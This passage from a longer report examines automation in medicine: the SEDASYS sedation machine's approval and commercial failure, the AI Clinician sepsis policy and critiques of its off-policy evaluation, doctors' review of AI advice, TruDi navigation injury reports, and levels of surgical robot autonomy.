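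The FDA's other objections are harder to answer. The trial compared SEDASYS with the midazolam sedation it would replace, but not with propofol given by an anaesthetist, who is the person the drug's label requires to give it. The trial could therefore show that the machine was better than midazolam without showing that a nurse could give propofol safely. It also hardly tested whether staff could rescue a patient, because nobody sedated with the machine needed a mask to help them breathe. Ethicon nevertheless argued that the trial had validated its staff training.

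According to the FDA, Ethicon appealed, then withdrew the appeal in November 2011, two weeks before a second panel was due to hear it. The agency approved the machine on 3 May 2013, after Ethicon accepted a training programme from an independent society and a requirement that an anaesthetist be on site.

### The conditions of approval

The FDA explained its staffing conditions in some detail. The hazards listed beside the first two conditions below are the usual clinical ones.

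| Condition | Hazard |
|---|---|
| Adults who are healthy or have only mild disease (classes I and II of the American Society of Anesthesiologists' scale) | Low oxygen does more harm to people with serious heart or lung disease |
| Minimal to moderate sedation, for colonoscopy and upper endoscopy only, never on a full stomach | Other procedures may need deeper sedation, and a sedated patient can inhale vomit |
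| One team member manages the sedation and takes no part in the procedure | Someone busy with the endoscope misses an alarm |
| That person has training in propofol, breathing monitors and blocked airways | The team doesn't notice excessive sedation or can't reverse it |
| An anaesthetist is immediately available on site | The team can't restore the patient's breathing |
| Ethicon carries out two studies after approval | The training doesn't work in ordinary clinics |

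The panel had also wanted an age limit of 70, but the FDA relied on the health classes instead.

The two studies could have ended the requirement for an anaesthetist on site. They were a stage gate, a criterion written in advance that a system must meet before its role is widened. In this case only the staffing would have changed, and the software would have stayed the same. The first study was to follow 866 patients and record how staff responded to alarms. One confirmed failure to respond would keep the requirement in place. This was a strict test, because if there were 300 alarms, for example, staff with a 99.5% chance of responding to each one would still miss at least one almost four times in five.

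The second study was to count how many of 7,430 patients an anaesthetist had to rescue. The staffing requirement would stay if there were two or more rescues, or even one caused by poor training. If the true rate were one rescue per 1,000 patients, there would be about seven rescues on average, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about half a percent. A pass would therefore have been strong evidence that the true rate was lower. Outsiders could have checked the result against the published criterion, which they can't do under the FDA's rule for insulin controllers.

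Neither study settled the matter, and the FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both as terminated. beudamed's *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System*, a copy of FDA records, shows that the agency approved a study protocol on 7 October 2014, after the first hospital had begun using the machine.

### What hospitals found

Four American hospitals took part in the initial launch. The fullest results come from Virginia Mason in Seattle, where Lin and colleagues followed 2,677 colonoscopies from September 2014 to August 2015. A trained nurse ran the machine on the gastroenterologist's orders, and an anaesthetist was available in the building. Two patients needed help breathing, given through a mask for less than a minute. One gastroenterologist called an anaesthesiologist, but the patient recovered before the anaesthesiologist had to act. Patients spent 31 minutes in the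 recovery room, compared with 46 minutes for those sedated with midazolam and fentanyl the year before.

In Lin, La Selva and colleagues' *Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation for Esophagogastroduodenoscopy Is Effective, Efficient, and Safe* (2019), six of 926 upper endoscopy patients needed the mask, about one in 150. The rate for colonoscopy was one in 1,300. The FDA had based its decision mainly on colonoscopy because it expected the longer procedure to reveal more problems with sedation. Low oxygen had been more common in upper endoscopy even in the main trial. At the 2009 panel, a proposal to exclude upper endoscopy had failed because nobody seconded it.

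These results are reassuring, but they came from a favourable setting. The gastroenterologists were very experienced, the colonoscopy patients had no chronic lung disease or heart failure, and several of the researchers had worked as consultants for the manufacturer. The hospital had no figures on complications from the previous year, but *The First US Clinical Experience With Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation* (Lin, Kozarek and colleagues, 2017) compared 244 of the early patients with 328 sedated the old way over the same period and found few complications in either group.

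At a hospital in Toledo, Ohio, the machine's sensitive alarm made extra work for nurses in the procedure room. The Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015) describes the machine repeatedly sounding a low-oxygen alarm while a nurse told the patient to take a deep breath, although the reporter considered the patient's readings fine. Patients were ready to leave 15 minutes after a colonoscopy, so the hospital was considering cutting a nursing shift in the recovery room.

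Ethicon began a recall of SEDASYS in May 2015 because disinfecting methods outside its instructions had damaged the plastic of the control unit, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

### Why it failed

Cost is the best-supported explanation. Gapinski (2016) reports that SEDASYS cost $150 to $200 a case, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthetist. But the hospital usually received one payment for the whole procedure and had to buy the machine's disposable parts out of it, whereas an anaesthetist could charge a separate fee. The machine could therefore save insurers and patients money while costing the hospital more. Loma Linda University Medical Center in California first used it for every eligible colonoscopy patient, then limited it to people who were hard to sedate, because of the cost and the longer set-up.

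Even at Virginia Mason, the financial benefit of SEDASYS looks small. The hospital told Ready that it paid Ethicon about $50 a case and did not have to buy the machines. At about 300 cases a month, the fees come to $15,000, roughly equal to the savings on recovery-room overtime, which Lin and colleagues put at just over $14,000 a month. Faster recovery may have brought in money in other ways. Andrew Ross, who ran gastroenterology there, told Gapinski that the company had called its decision purely economic. Ethicon denied that safety played a part, and Johnson & Johnson was restructuring its device business at the time.

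Others blame the limits on what the machine could do. *Case study*, from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, argues that the machine was less useful because it could lower the dose but needed a clinician to raise it. At Virginia Mason, this doesn't seem to have often left patients too lightly sedated. Marked agitation from too little sedation occurred in 4 of the 2,677 colonoscopies and 15 of the 926 upper endoscopies. The limit to moderate sedation may have mattered more commercially, since Ready reports that more patients and gastroenterologists were choosing deep sedation, which only an anaesthetist could provide. The machine was also restricted to healthier patients, so hospitals had fewer cases over which to spread its cost.

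The third explanation is opposition from anaesthetists. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* reports that the American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the FDA's refusal and doubted that the machine could prevent or manage a loss of consciousness. After the approval, the society issued guidance for hospitals adopting SEDASYS. MIT Technology Review's *Automated Anesthesiologist Suffers a Painful Defeat* (2016) says that the society dropped its opposition once the company agreed to limit the machine to procedures such as colonoscopy. But the application the FDA refused was already limited to colonoscopy and upper endoscopy in healthier adults, so that limit can't have been the concession. The main additions in 2013 were the independent training and the anaesthetist on site, and the FDA had its own reasons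 for both. Opposition from its own anaesthetists could still stop a hospital from adopting the machine. Otto Lin told Ready that Virginia Mason probably couldn't have adopted it if its anaesthetists had objected.

### An anaesthetist on site

The FDA defined "immediately available" as being on site to respond to an emergency. It set no response time in minutes and didn't specify whether an anaesthetist in the middle of another operation would count. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who chaired the anaesthesiologists' committee on SEDASYS, told Gapinski that the wording was unclear. A hospital could meet the condition on paper by listing an anaesthetist on a rota. But if a patient stopped breathing, waiting for a busy anaesthetist three floors away instead of a free one next door could be fatal.

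The condition also ruled out some of the customers who stood to gain most, because a clinic with no anaesthetist could not legally use the machine without hiring one. A clinic with enough anaesthetists could have them give the propofol and charge for it. That left hospitals like Virginia Mason, which had anaesthetists in the building but too few for every endoscopy. The condition was a reasonable safety measure, because nobody had shown that the training was enough. But lifting it required evidence from thousands of patients at hospitals that used the machine under the condition, and few hospitals were willing to do that.

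Once SEDASYS was no longer available, nurses at Virginia Mason gave propofol through ordinary programmable pumps, following the same dosing and safety rules they had used with the machine. Lin and colleagues report excellent experience in the first 200 or so cases. This suggests that much of the safety of SEDASYS had come from trained staff and fixed dose limits, though 200 cases are far too few to show that its automatic stop was unnecessary.

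### Closed-loop anaesthesia in 2025 and 2026

Most countries outside the United States have a different kind of automation for propofol. In target-controlled infusion, the anaesthetist chooses a drug concentration and software uses a model of the body to set the pump. No reading from the patient changes the dose, so it isn't a closed loop. *Propofol-based deep sedation for colonoscopy* (2025) notes that this method, the usual one elsewhere, is still not approved in the United States. Some countries let specially trained nurses or endoscopists give sedation on their own, while others require an anaesthesiologist, according to *Current and Emerging Sedation Practices for Colonoscopy* (2025). A machine approved for use with one set of staff may therefore need new evidence before a country with different staffing rules can use it.

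Full closed loops go well beyond SEDASYS because they can raise the dose as well as lower it, and they are still mostly in trials. The ciprofol trial that Rokach describes tests a learned controller of this kind and includes the sort of comparison with anaesthetists that the FDA wanted from Ethicon. If the controller does as well as the anaesthetists, that will be evidence about dosing, but a hospital would still need to know who can open the patient's airway and how quickly that person can get there.

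## The AI Clinician for sepsis: a learned treatment policy held to advice

Engineers wrote the rules that SEDASYS followed, but the AI Clinician, a sepsis treatment system from Imperial College London, learned its recommendations from old hospital records. Its developers offer the recommendations as advice, and a doctor would still set every dose.

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure often drops, and doctors raise it by giving fluid through a vein. If fluid isn't enough, they add vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. By then the patient is in septic shock, which has a hospital death rate of over 40%, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

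Doctors have traditionally aimed for an average blood pressure above 65 mmHg. A monitor shows within minutes whether they have reached it, but not whether they used the right mix of fluid and vasopressor. Too much fluid can make organs fail, and too much vasopressor can raise blood pressure enough to cause bleeding or a stroke. Doctors still disagree about the balance, so treatment varies widely. That made the problem attractive for machine learning but also makes the resulting advice hard to check.

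### Learning from doctors' past decisions

Reinforcement learning normally works by trial and error. Trying out doses on patients would be unethical, so *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used records of doses that doctors had already given.

| Term | Meaning | In the AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| State | A summary of the patient at one moment | One of 750 groups of similar patients, based on 48 measurements over four hours |
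| Action | What the doctor can do next | One of 25 pairs of doses, from five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor |
| Reward | A score for the outcome | +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days, −100 if not |
| Policy | A rule that picks an action for each state | A list of 750 recommended dose pairs |
| Value | The average reward to expect from following a policy | A number between −100 and +100 |

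The lowest dose level is zero, and each of the other four covers a quarter of the nonzero doses doctors gave. The records covered 17,083 intensive care admissions in Boston, and the team trained the system on 80% of them.

The computer first counted what followed each action. If doctors gave one pair of doses 200 times to patients in a certain state, and 60 of those patients moved to a particular next state, it put the chance of that move at 30%. The researchers left out moves that had happened fewer than five times, to keep the system from recommending treatments that doctors hardly ever used. The computer then calculated the value of each action:

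value of action = sum over possible next states of: chance × (reward + 0.99 × value of next state)

The 0.99 makes a distant reward count slightly less than a near one. The calculation started from a random policy, worked out the value of every state and changed the policy to choose the best action in each one. It repeated these steps until no change improved the policy.

In an invented example of the final treatment step, 90 of 100 patients given more vasopressor survive, for a score of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. Of 100 given more fluid, 80 survive, for a score of 60. The system therefore recommends the vasopressor, which is correct only if the two groups were equally ill. If doctors gave extra fluid to patients who looked sicker in ways the 48 measurements don't capture, those patients' deaths lower the fluid's score even if the fluid didn't cause them. Statisticians call this confounding,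 and adding more records of the same kind doesn't remove it.

The team built 500 versions with different patient groupings, kept the one with the highest cautious estimate of its value, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to other American intensive care units. This version recommended less fluid than doctors had given, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%. Its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment.

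A value of 84.5 implies that fewer than 8% of patients would die, but 16.4% of them actually died in hospital. In the previous 10 to 15 years, researchers had found no new treatment that reduced deaths from sepsis, so an improvement of that size needed very good evidence.

### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

Nobody had treated a patient by the new policy, so the researchers had to estimate its results from patients whose doctors had used their own judgement. This is called off-policy evaluation. Their method, a form of importance sampling, gives most weight to patients whose doctors did what the policy recommends. For each decision, it divides the chance that the policy would take the recorded action by the chance that doctors would take it. A patient's weight is the product of these ratios over the whole stay.

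In an invented example, 100 patients in the same state need one decision each. Doctors gave 20 of them a vasopressor, and 16 survived. They gave the other 80 fluid, and 56 survived, so overall survival was 72%. The new policy always chooses the vasopressor. Each of the 20 therefore has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, and each of the 80 has a weight of 0 ÷ 0.8 = 0. Weighted survival is (16 × 5) ÷ (20 × 5), or 80%.

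The policy seems to save eight more people in every hundred, but this estimate is based on 20 patients and is wrong if they were less ill to begin with.

The weights shrink quickly because real patients need many decisions. If doctors and the policy agree 70% of the time on each of 13 decisions, they agree on all 13 for only about 1% of patients. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), three of whom also worked on the AI Clinician, measured this in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, using a similar learned policy and sepsis records from the same Boston database. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had any weight. These patients stayed only 3.7 four-hour blocks on average, against 13 for patients generally. Even a policy of always doing what doctors most often do matched only 167 patients.

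The same method can favour an obviously bad policy. In one of the group's tests, never giving fluid or vasopressors looked better than every other policy, because most of the patients who had received neither didn't need them.

The Imperial team avoided weights of exactly zero by treating the AI Clinician's policy as if it followed its own advice 99% of the time and picked some other action 1% of the time. Every patient is then included in the calculation, though most have very little weight. Because 24 other actions share that 1%, each time a clinician's action differs from the policy's advice, the numerator of the ratio becomes about 2,400 times smaller than if they had agreed.

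A standard check is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the invented example it is 100² ÷ (20 × 5²) = 20. If one of those 20 patients had a weight of 100 and the others a weight of 1, it would be about 1.4. Larger databases haven't solved the problem. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs to prevent clots after a stroke, 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6. That is 0.2% of the total, and a common rule-of-thumb minimum is 10%.

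The 2018 paper's second kind of evidence was that deaths were lowest among patients whose doses came closest to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues had already shown that such a pattern can be weak evidence for a policy. They drew the same sort of graph for random doses and for no treatment, and got much the same curve. Sicker patients receive bigger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that recommends small doses will appear to match the doses survivors received.

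They also repeated the learning on the same records with a different random start for grouping the patients into 100 states. The new recommendations matched the first set only 26% of the time. A doctor who gets one of these recommendations can't tell how much of it came from the patients rather than the grouping.

### The critics and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that the no-drug policy beat the doctors in most of the 500 versions graphed in the original paper. They argued that importance sampling leaves out patients who died despite good care if the policy would have treated them differently. A policy could therefore score well by choosing different treatments from the doctors' in the hardest cases.

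Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour blocks. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on a vasopressor within one block, which then shows a normal average pressure and a vasopressor dose. The system could learn from this to recommend vasopressors for patients with normal pressure. When they built their own version, it recommended no treatment for one patient whose pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour period.

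In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that their work was a proof of concept, nowhere near ready to dose patients. They pointed out that the critics had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so one odd case from that version was weak evidence about the original. They accepted that four-hour intervals were coarse and called them a compromise with the available data.

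Those are fair answers, but the reply about the scoring is less convincing. The Imperial team explained that the no-drug policy scores well because the method judges it only on the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician can't be benefiting from the same bias, since it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. That rules out a preference for doing nothing, but the patients whose treatment matched the policy could still differ in some other way from those whose treatment didn't.

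They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded treatments matched the recommended one, so the advice was rarely bizarre. But 5% is little evidence for a single decision, let alone 13 in a row, and in the other 237 states the share was 5% or less. Simulated patients given doctors' usual treatments died at almost exactly the real rate (22.47% against 22.5%), which supports the model of ordinary care but does not show what would happen under the new policy.

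### Writing down what would be dangerous

The Imperial group then turned to the more manageable question of which doses are very bad. Experienced doctors can agree on some of these, even though nobody knows the best dose in sepsis. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) worked with clinicians to define four hazardous scenarios, two of underdosing and two of overdosing. They then counted how often doctors had made each decision in the Boston records.

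| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and almost no fluid | 53.7% of 29,089 occasions |
| High blood pressure | The maximum dose of vasopressor | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| Very low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 54% of 661 |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | The maximum dose of fluid | 37.4% of 9,409 |

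The AI Clinician made these decisions less often than doctors did in three of the scenarios. The difference in the third row of the table was too small to be sure of.

The doctors' figures probably look worse than they should. Doctors who left low blood pressure untreated tended to have patients who were less ill in other ways, and some may have done so deliberately. The researchers tried to exclude people at the end of life, but they say some will have remained. A surgical patient with a brain haemorrhage may also need high blood pressure.

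Next the team retrained the system, subtracting 30 points from its reward for each hazardous decision. Doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions across 984,269 decision points. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079, and the retrained one 18,929, about 12% fewer than the doctors.

That still leaves many hazardous recommendations. A penalty during training makes a bad recommendation less likely but doesn't block it. The researchers had already defined the four scenarios with numerical thresholds, so a separate deterministic rule could have withheld every hazardous recommendation in those scenarios and called a doctor. That rule would still miss dangers nobody had listed, such as giving fluid rapidly to someone with heart failure, which the researchers name as future work.

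Festor and colleagues also reran off-policy evaluation, which gave the original policy a value of 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the doctors 0. If the scale was still the one from 2018, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient treated under the original policy survives sepsis. The hazard counts are much more useful evidence than that score, because anyone with access to the records can repeat them.

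### Towards the bedside

The Imperial College London team planned to go from simulation to a silent trial before showing the advice to doctors on duty. *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is the protocol for the silent trial, which aimed to confirm that the software runs reliably on live data in four intensive care units at two NHS trusts. A registry entry on Syfrah adds that off-duty clinicians looked at batches of patient data with the names removed, to check whether the advice was safe for current British patients.

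The same entry describes a second study, XP2, in which the system runs at the bedsides of real patients. According to MedPath's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, clinicians are shown the recommendations to find out whether they accept the tool and whether it works technically. Even complete success on both counts would not show whether it saves lives. As with the learned ventilator policies, the published evidence of benefit is retrospective.

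In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (October 2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues wrote that earlier evaluations of AI advice for sepsis had either studied the software alone or measured whether clinicians accepted the advice, whether the advice was good or bad. It was still unclear whether using such systems would improve decisions in practice.

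### Do doctors catch bad advice?

The Imperial group's papers sometimes call the system's suggestions "semi-autonomous", as in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Because a doctor decides on each suggestion, the system is decision support, and its safety depends on the doctor noticing when the advice is wrong.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested this in a mock intensive care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors saw six patients. For each patient, they chose doses, saw a recommendation and chose again, then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The researchers had invented all the recommendations, and for two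 of the six patients the recommended dose was dangerously high or low.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The 92% figure in the paper's summary also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have prevented the error. But doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If 1 in 100 recommendations on a ward were unsafe, then at those rates doctors would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000, and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Most of their objections would be unnecessary, and people in that position tend to object less over time.

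The nurse then tried to talk each doctor out of one decision about unsafe advice. Two of the 38, both junior, gave in and let the dose go ahead. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), which helps only if a senior doctor is free to give one.

Doctors on a real ward would probably catch a smaller share of the bad doses, for several reasons. The doctors in the study had no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system on live patients. The bad doses were extreme by design and appeared a third of the time, often enough to keep anyone alert. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists often went along with wrong suggestions after a run of correct ones.

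Explanations may not help doctors much. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, recorded where 19 of the doctors looked in the same room. The doctors fixated on the AI screen 962 times on average when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. There was no clear increase for the four kinds of explanation beside it, though a study of 19 people could have missed a modest one. The finding is still a concern for any legal test that relies on clinicians being able to review the basis of advice, because they may not review it even when they can.

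Sivaraman and colleagues studied less obvious errors, using a different learned system for the same two treatments. On 6,928 past patients, the system scored better than the doctors overall, but its advantage disappeared in complicated cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. The team then gave 228 American critical care doctors four to six such cases on paper. Five sepsis specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

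| What doctors saw | Chose a top-rated treatment | Would have, by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

When given a single recommendation, the doctors did far better than the software would have done alone. They often adjusted poor advice rather than accepting or ignoring it, moving to a treatment next to it on the grid, for example by keeping the recommended fluid and changing the vasopressor. Some said a surprising recommendation made them think again about the patient.

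The doctors also showed automation bias. They chose the exact recommended treatment 26.8% of the time when they could see it, compared with 8.0% when they couldn't, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. None of the three formats beat unaided doctors by a statistically reliable margin, and the specialists' ratings are a proxy for patient survival. This is still the best evidence here that a doctor adds something to a learned sepsis policy, and it comes from the cases where the policy is weakest.

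### What happens to the doctors' own skill

These experiments last an hour or less. A doctor who takes advice every day for a year might get worse at judging it. The most discussed evidence of that comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the video.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI in colonoscopy. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648.

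A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients. But the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI or go without, so a change in workload or in the kind of patient could explain part of the fall. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have paid less attention when they knew the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill but no better for the patients being examined.

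A similar loss of skill would be harder to detect in sepsis care. An endoscopy clinic can count the adenomas its doctors find, but an intensive care unit has no such count of well-chosen doses, so its doctors could become worse at spotting bad advice for years before anyone noticed.

### Better checking or tighter limits

One interpretation is that advice needs better checking. A hospital could have doctors write down a dose before they see the recommendation, as they did in the Imperial simulation, and could guarantee junior staff a senior opinion. It could show one recommendation instead of several. It could also use a simulator to measure how often its doctors catch planted errors after a long run of good advice and with other patients waiting.

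Limiting the software to advice makes most sense when decisions come hours apart and the doctor has information the software lacks. It also helps if a doctor can spot the worst errors. The AI Clinician's decisions mostly fit that description. They come every four hours, and a doctor at the bedside may know about a leaking heart valve or a patient's wish to stop treatment.

The other reading is that human review adds less safety than people assume, and that software acting alone within tight limits could be safer than software that needs a busy doctor to approve every suggestion. In the Imperial simulation, 17% of the unsafe doses would have gone ahead unless someone senior stepped in. Many of these doses were so extreme that fixed upper and lower limits, set for each patient, would have blocked them without anyone having to notice. Fatigue and persuasive colleagues can sway a doctor's review,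 but they would not affect fixed limits.

Poor human review is a reason to let a device act on its own only under certain conditions. The device must be able to measure within minutes whether its action worked. Each step must be small and reversible, with a cap on the total, and there must be a safe fallback mode. Adjustments must also be so frequent that a person asked to approve them all would stop reading them. Insulin pumps come close to meeting these conditions, but the AI Clinician doesn't, because the outcome it is meant to improve is measured 90 days later and nobody can quickly remove several litres of fluid from a patient. Poor review therefore doesn't justify letting it set doses itself, particularly since the similar system in the 2026 experiment would have picked a top-rated treatment in fewer than a third of the hard cases.

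Part of sepsis treatment does meet the conditions, though. Festor and colleagues mention that intensive care doctors usually prescribe a target blood pressure rather than an exact vasopressor rate, and the nurse adjusts the pump to reach it. A closed loop could take over those adjustments, with the doctor choosing the target and the maximum dose, while any advice about the overall mix of fluid and vasopressor remained advice. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that several teams were building such loops, but objected that they only automate existing guidelines and don't help anyone decide which patients need which treatment. That is true, but it would also make such a loop easier to test. The hospital would still have to keep its nurses in practice at adjusting the pump by hand for whenever the loop stopped.

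## Surgery: navigation that only advises, and robots that can cut

When a surgeon works deep in the sinuses, thin bone hides the brain and the carotid arteries that supply it. Many surgeons therefore use a navigation system, which tracks the tip of an instrument and shows its position on a scan of the patient's head. The software doesn't move any instruments, so its role is observation, or decision support if it also suggests a route. But the surgeon has less to check it against than a doctor with doubts about a sepsis recommendation, who can look at the patient's blood pressure before changing a dose.

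### The TruDi navigation system

In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to its TruDi navigation system, which it had been selling for about three years. The new software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026).

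Before the change, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then it has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi misled surgeons about where their instruments were. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid through the nose, and in another case a surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

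Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One also alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these claims. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases aren't independent evidence about the software.

Acclarent denies the allegations and argues in court that it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It sees no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury.

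### What the reports can't show

Reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years). But nobody can calculate the risk per operation without knowing how many operations used TruDi. If surgeons had used it 2,000 times a year before the change and 18,000 times a year afterwards (invented figures), the risk per operation would be about the same.

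Publicity about AI or a lawsuit may also prompt more surgeons to report near misses. Surgeons can choose whether to report these, while manufacturers must report serious injuries they learn of. The FDA also warns that it may receive several reports of one incident and reports often lack detail.

Even a real rise in the injury rate would not show that AI caused it. Less experienced surgeons may have started using the system, or the company may have changed something else at the same time. Most of the alleged errors also concern the instrument's position, which a navigation system has to display with or without AI. A mismatch between the scan and the patient's head could cause the same errors.

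Another case in the Reuters investigation shows that a report doesn't establish that a device failed. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. That may be right, but the company declined to explain fully what had happened in each case, and outsiders don't have the recordings to check.

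To find out whether the AI made TruDi less safe, an investigator would need to know how many operations used each software version and have recordings of what the screen showed. If surgeons had touched a known landmark with the instrument during each operation, the investigator could replay the recordings through the old and new software and measure how far each placed the tip from that landmark. This would test the software without waiting for more injuries. These data may not exist, since the US doesn't require most AI-enabled devices to be tested on patients before they are sold. Makers can instead show that a device is similar to an earlier one, which may have had no AI.

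### When advice works like control

Decision support protects patients only if the person receiving the advice has another way to judge it. According to Reuters, a lawyer for one stroke patient claimed in a court hearing that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". The claim is unproven, but the hazard is plausible, because even a careful surgeon can be in the wrong place if the screen is off by a few millimetres.

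In the Imperial sepsis simulation, doctors stopped most of the unsafe doses, but those doses were extreme, whereas an instrument tip drawn four millimetres from its true position looks just like one drawn correctly. The surgeon's decision about where to cut is meant to be an independent check, but the surgeon can't detect this error from the screen and can't reverse the cut afterwards. Protection has to come from something other than the screen, such as touching a visible landmark with the instrument before each risky step.

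### What cleared robots do by themselves

Most surgical robots have no autonomy. With the widely used da Vinci system, a surgeon at a console controls every movement of the instruments. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) sorted 49 robots the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023 into five levels. This table's descriptions of the top two levels come from the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

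| Level | What the robot does | Example | Number cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | Da Vinci | 42 |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out a programmed action for one task | AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a water jet, following a treatment map | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Produces a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | TSolution One mills bone for a knee or hip implant | 3 |
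| 4. High autonomy | Performs a whole procedure with minimal human intervention | None | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates with no human involvement | None | 0 |

Levels 2 and 3 are supervised action, because the surgeon reviews the plan or action before the robot starts, then watches and can intervene. Other researchers number the levels differently. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) puts bone milling at level 4 of a six-level scale, along with laser eye surgery. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and the laser then cuts in a programmed sequence.

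A level doesn't measure danger either, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. One of the three robots at level 3 harvests hair follicles for transplants, while a surgeon using a level 1 robot can cut a major artery.

Programmed cutting suits bone and the eye because they can be held where the plan expects them, while soft tissue stretches and slides as soon as an instrument pulls on it. The cleared robots also make little use of machine learning. Only two of the 49 had machine learning features in their FDA submissions, for jobs such as moving the camera and taking measurements. Three more companies advertised machine learning that their FDA summaries did not mention.

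### SRT-H and the pig gallbladders

In *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2021) reported the first autonomous keyhole surgery in live animals, in which their robot, STAR, sewed together pigs' bowels. The operator chose among plans that the software generated. STAR relied on hand-written logic and could follow near-infrared markers placed on the tissue.

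The Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, or SRT-H, learns from demonstrations instead. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on gallbladder removal, using two models to control a da Vinci robot. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a planning model uses the five latest camera frames to choose the next step every three seconds and expresses it in words, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. If it detects that the robot needs to correct itself, it issues an instruction such as "move right arm to the right". The second model turns the chosen instruction into about two seconds of movement.

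The training data came from about 17 hours of recordings of people operating the robot on 34 pig gallbladders. According to the project page, *SRT-H* (2025), the demonstrators sometimes put the robot into a bad position on purpose, for example by missing a grasp, and then showed how to recover.

The team then tested SRT-H on eight new gallbladders, all outside the animals' bodies. It completed all 17 steps of grasping, clipping and cutting on every one. People loaded the clips and changed the tools but did not guide the robot. ZME Science reports that it corrected itself about six times per operation. Once, the clip applier was about to close on both tubes, and the planner redirected it to one. The planner was 95% accurate at recognising when a correction was needed, but only 70% accurate at choosing the correction. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert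 surgeon but took about 41% longer.

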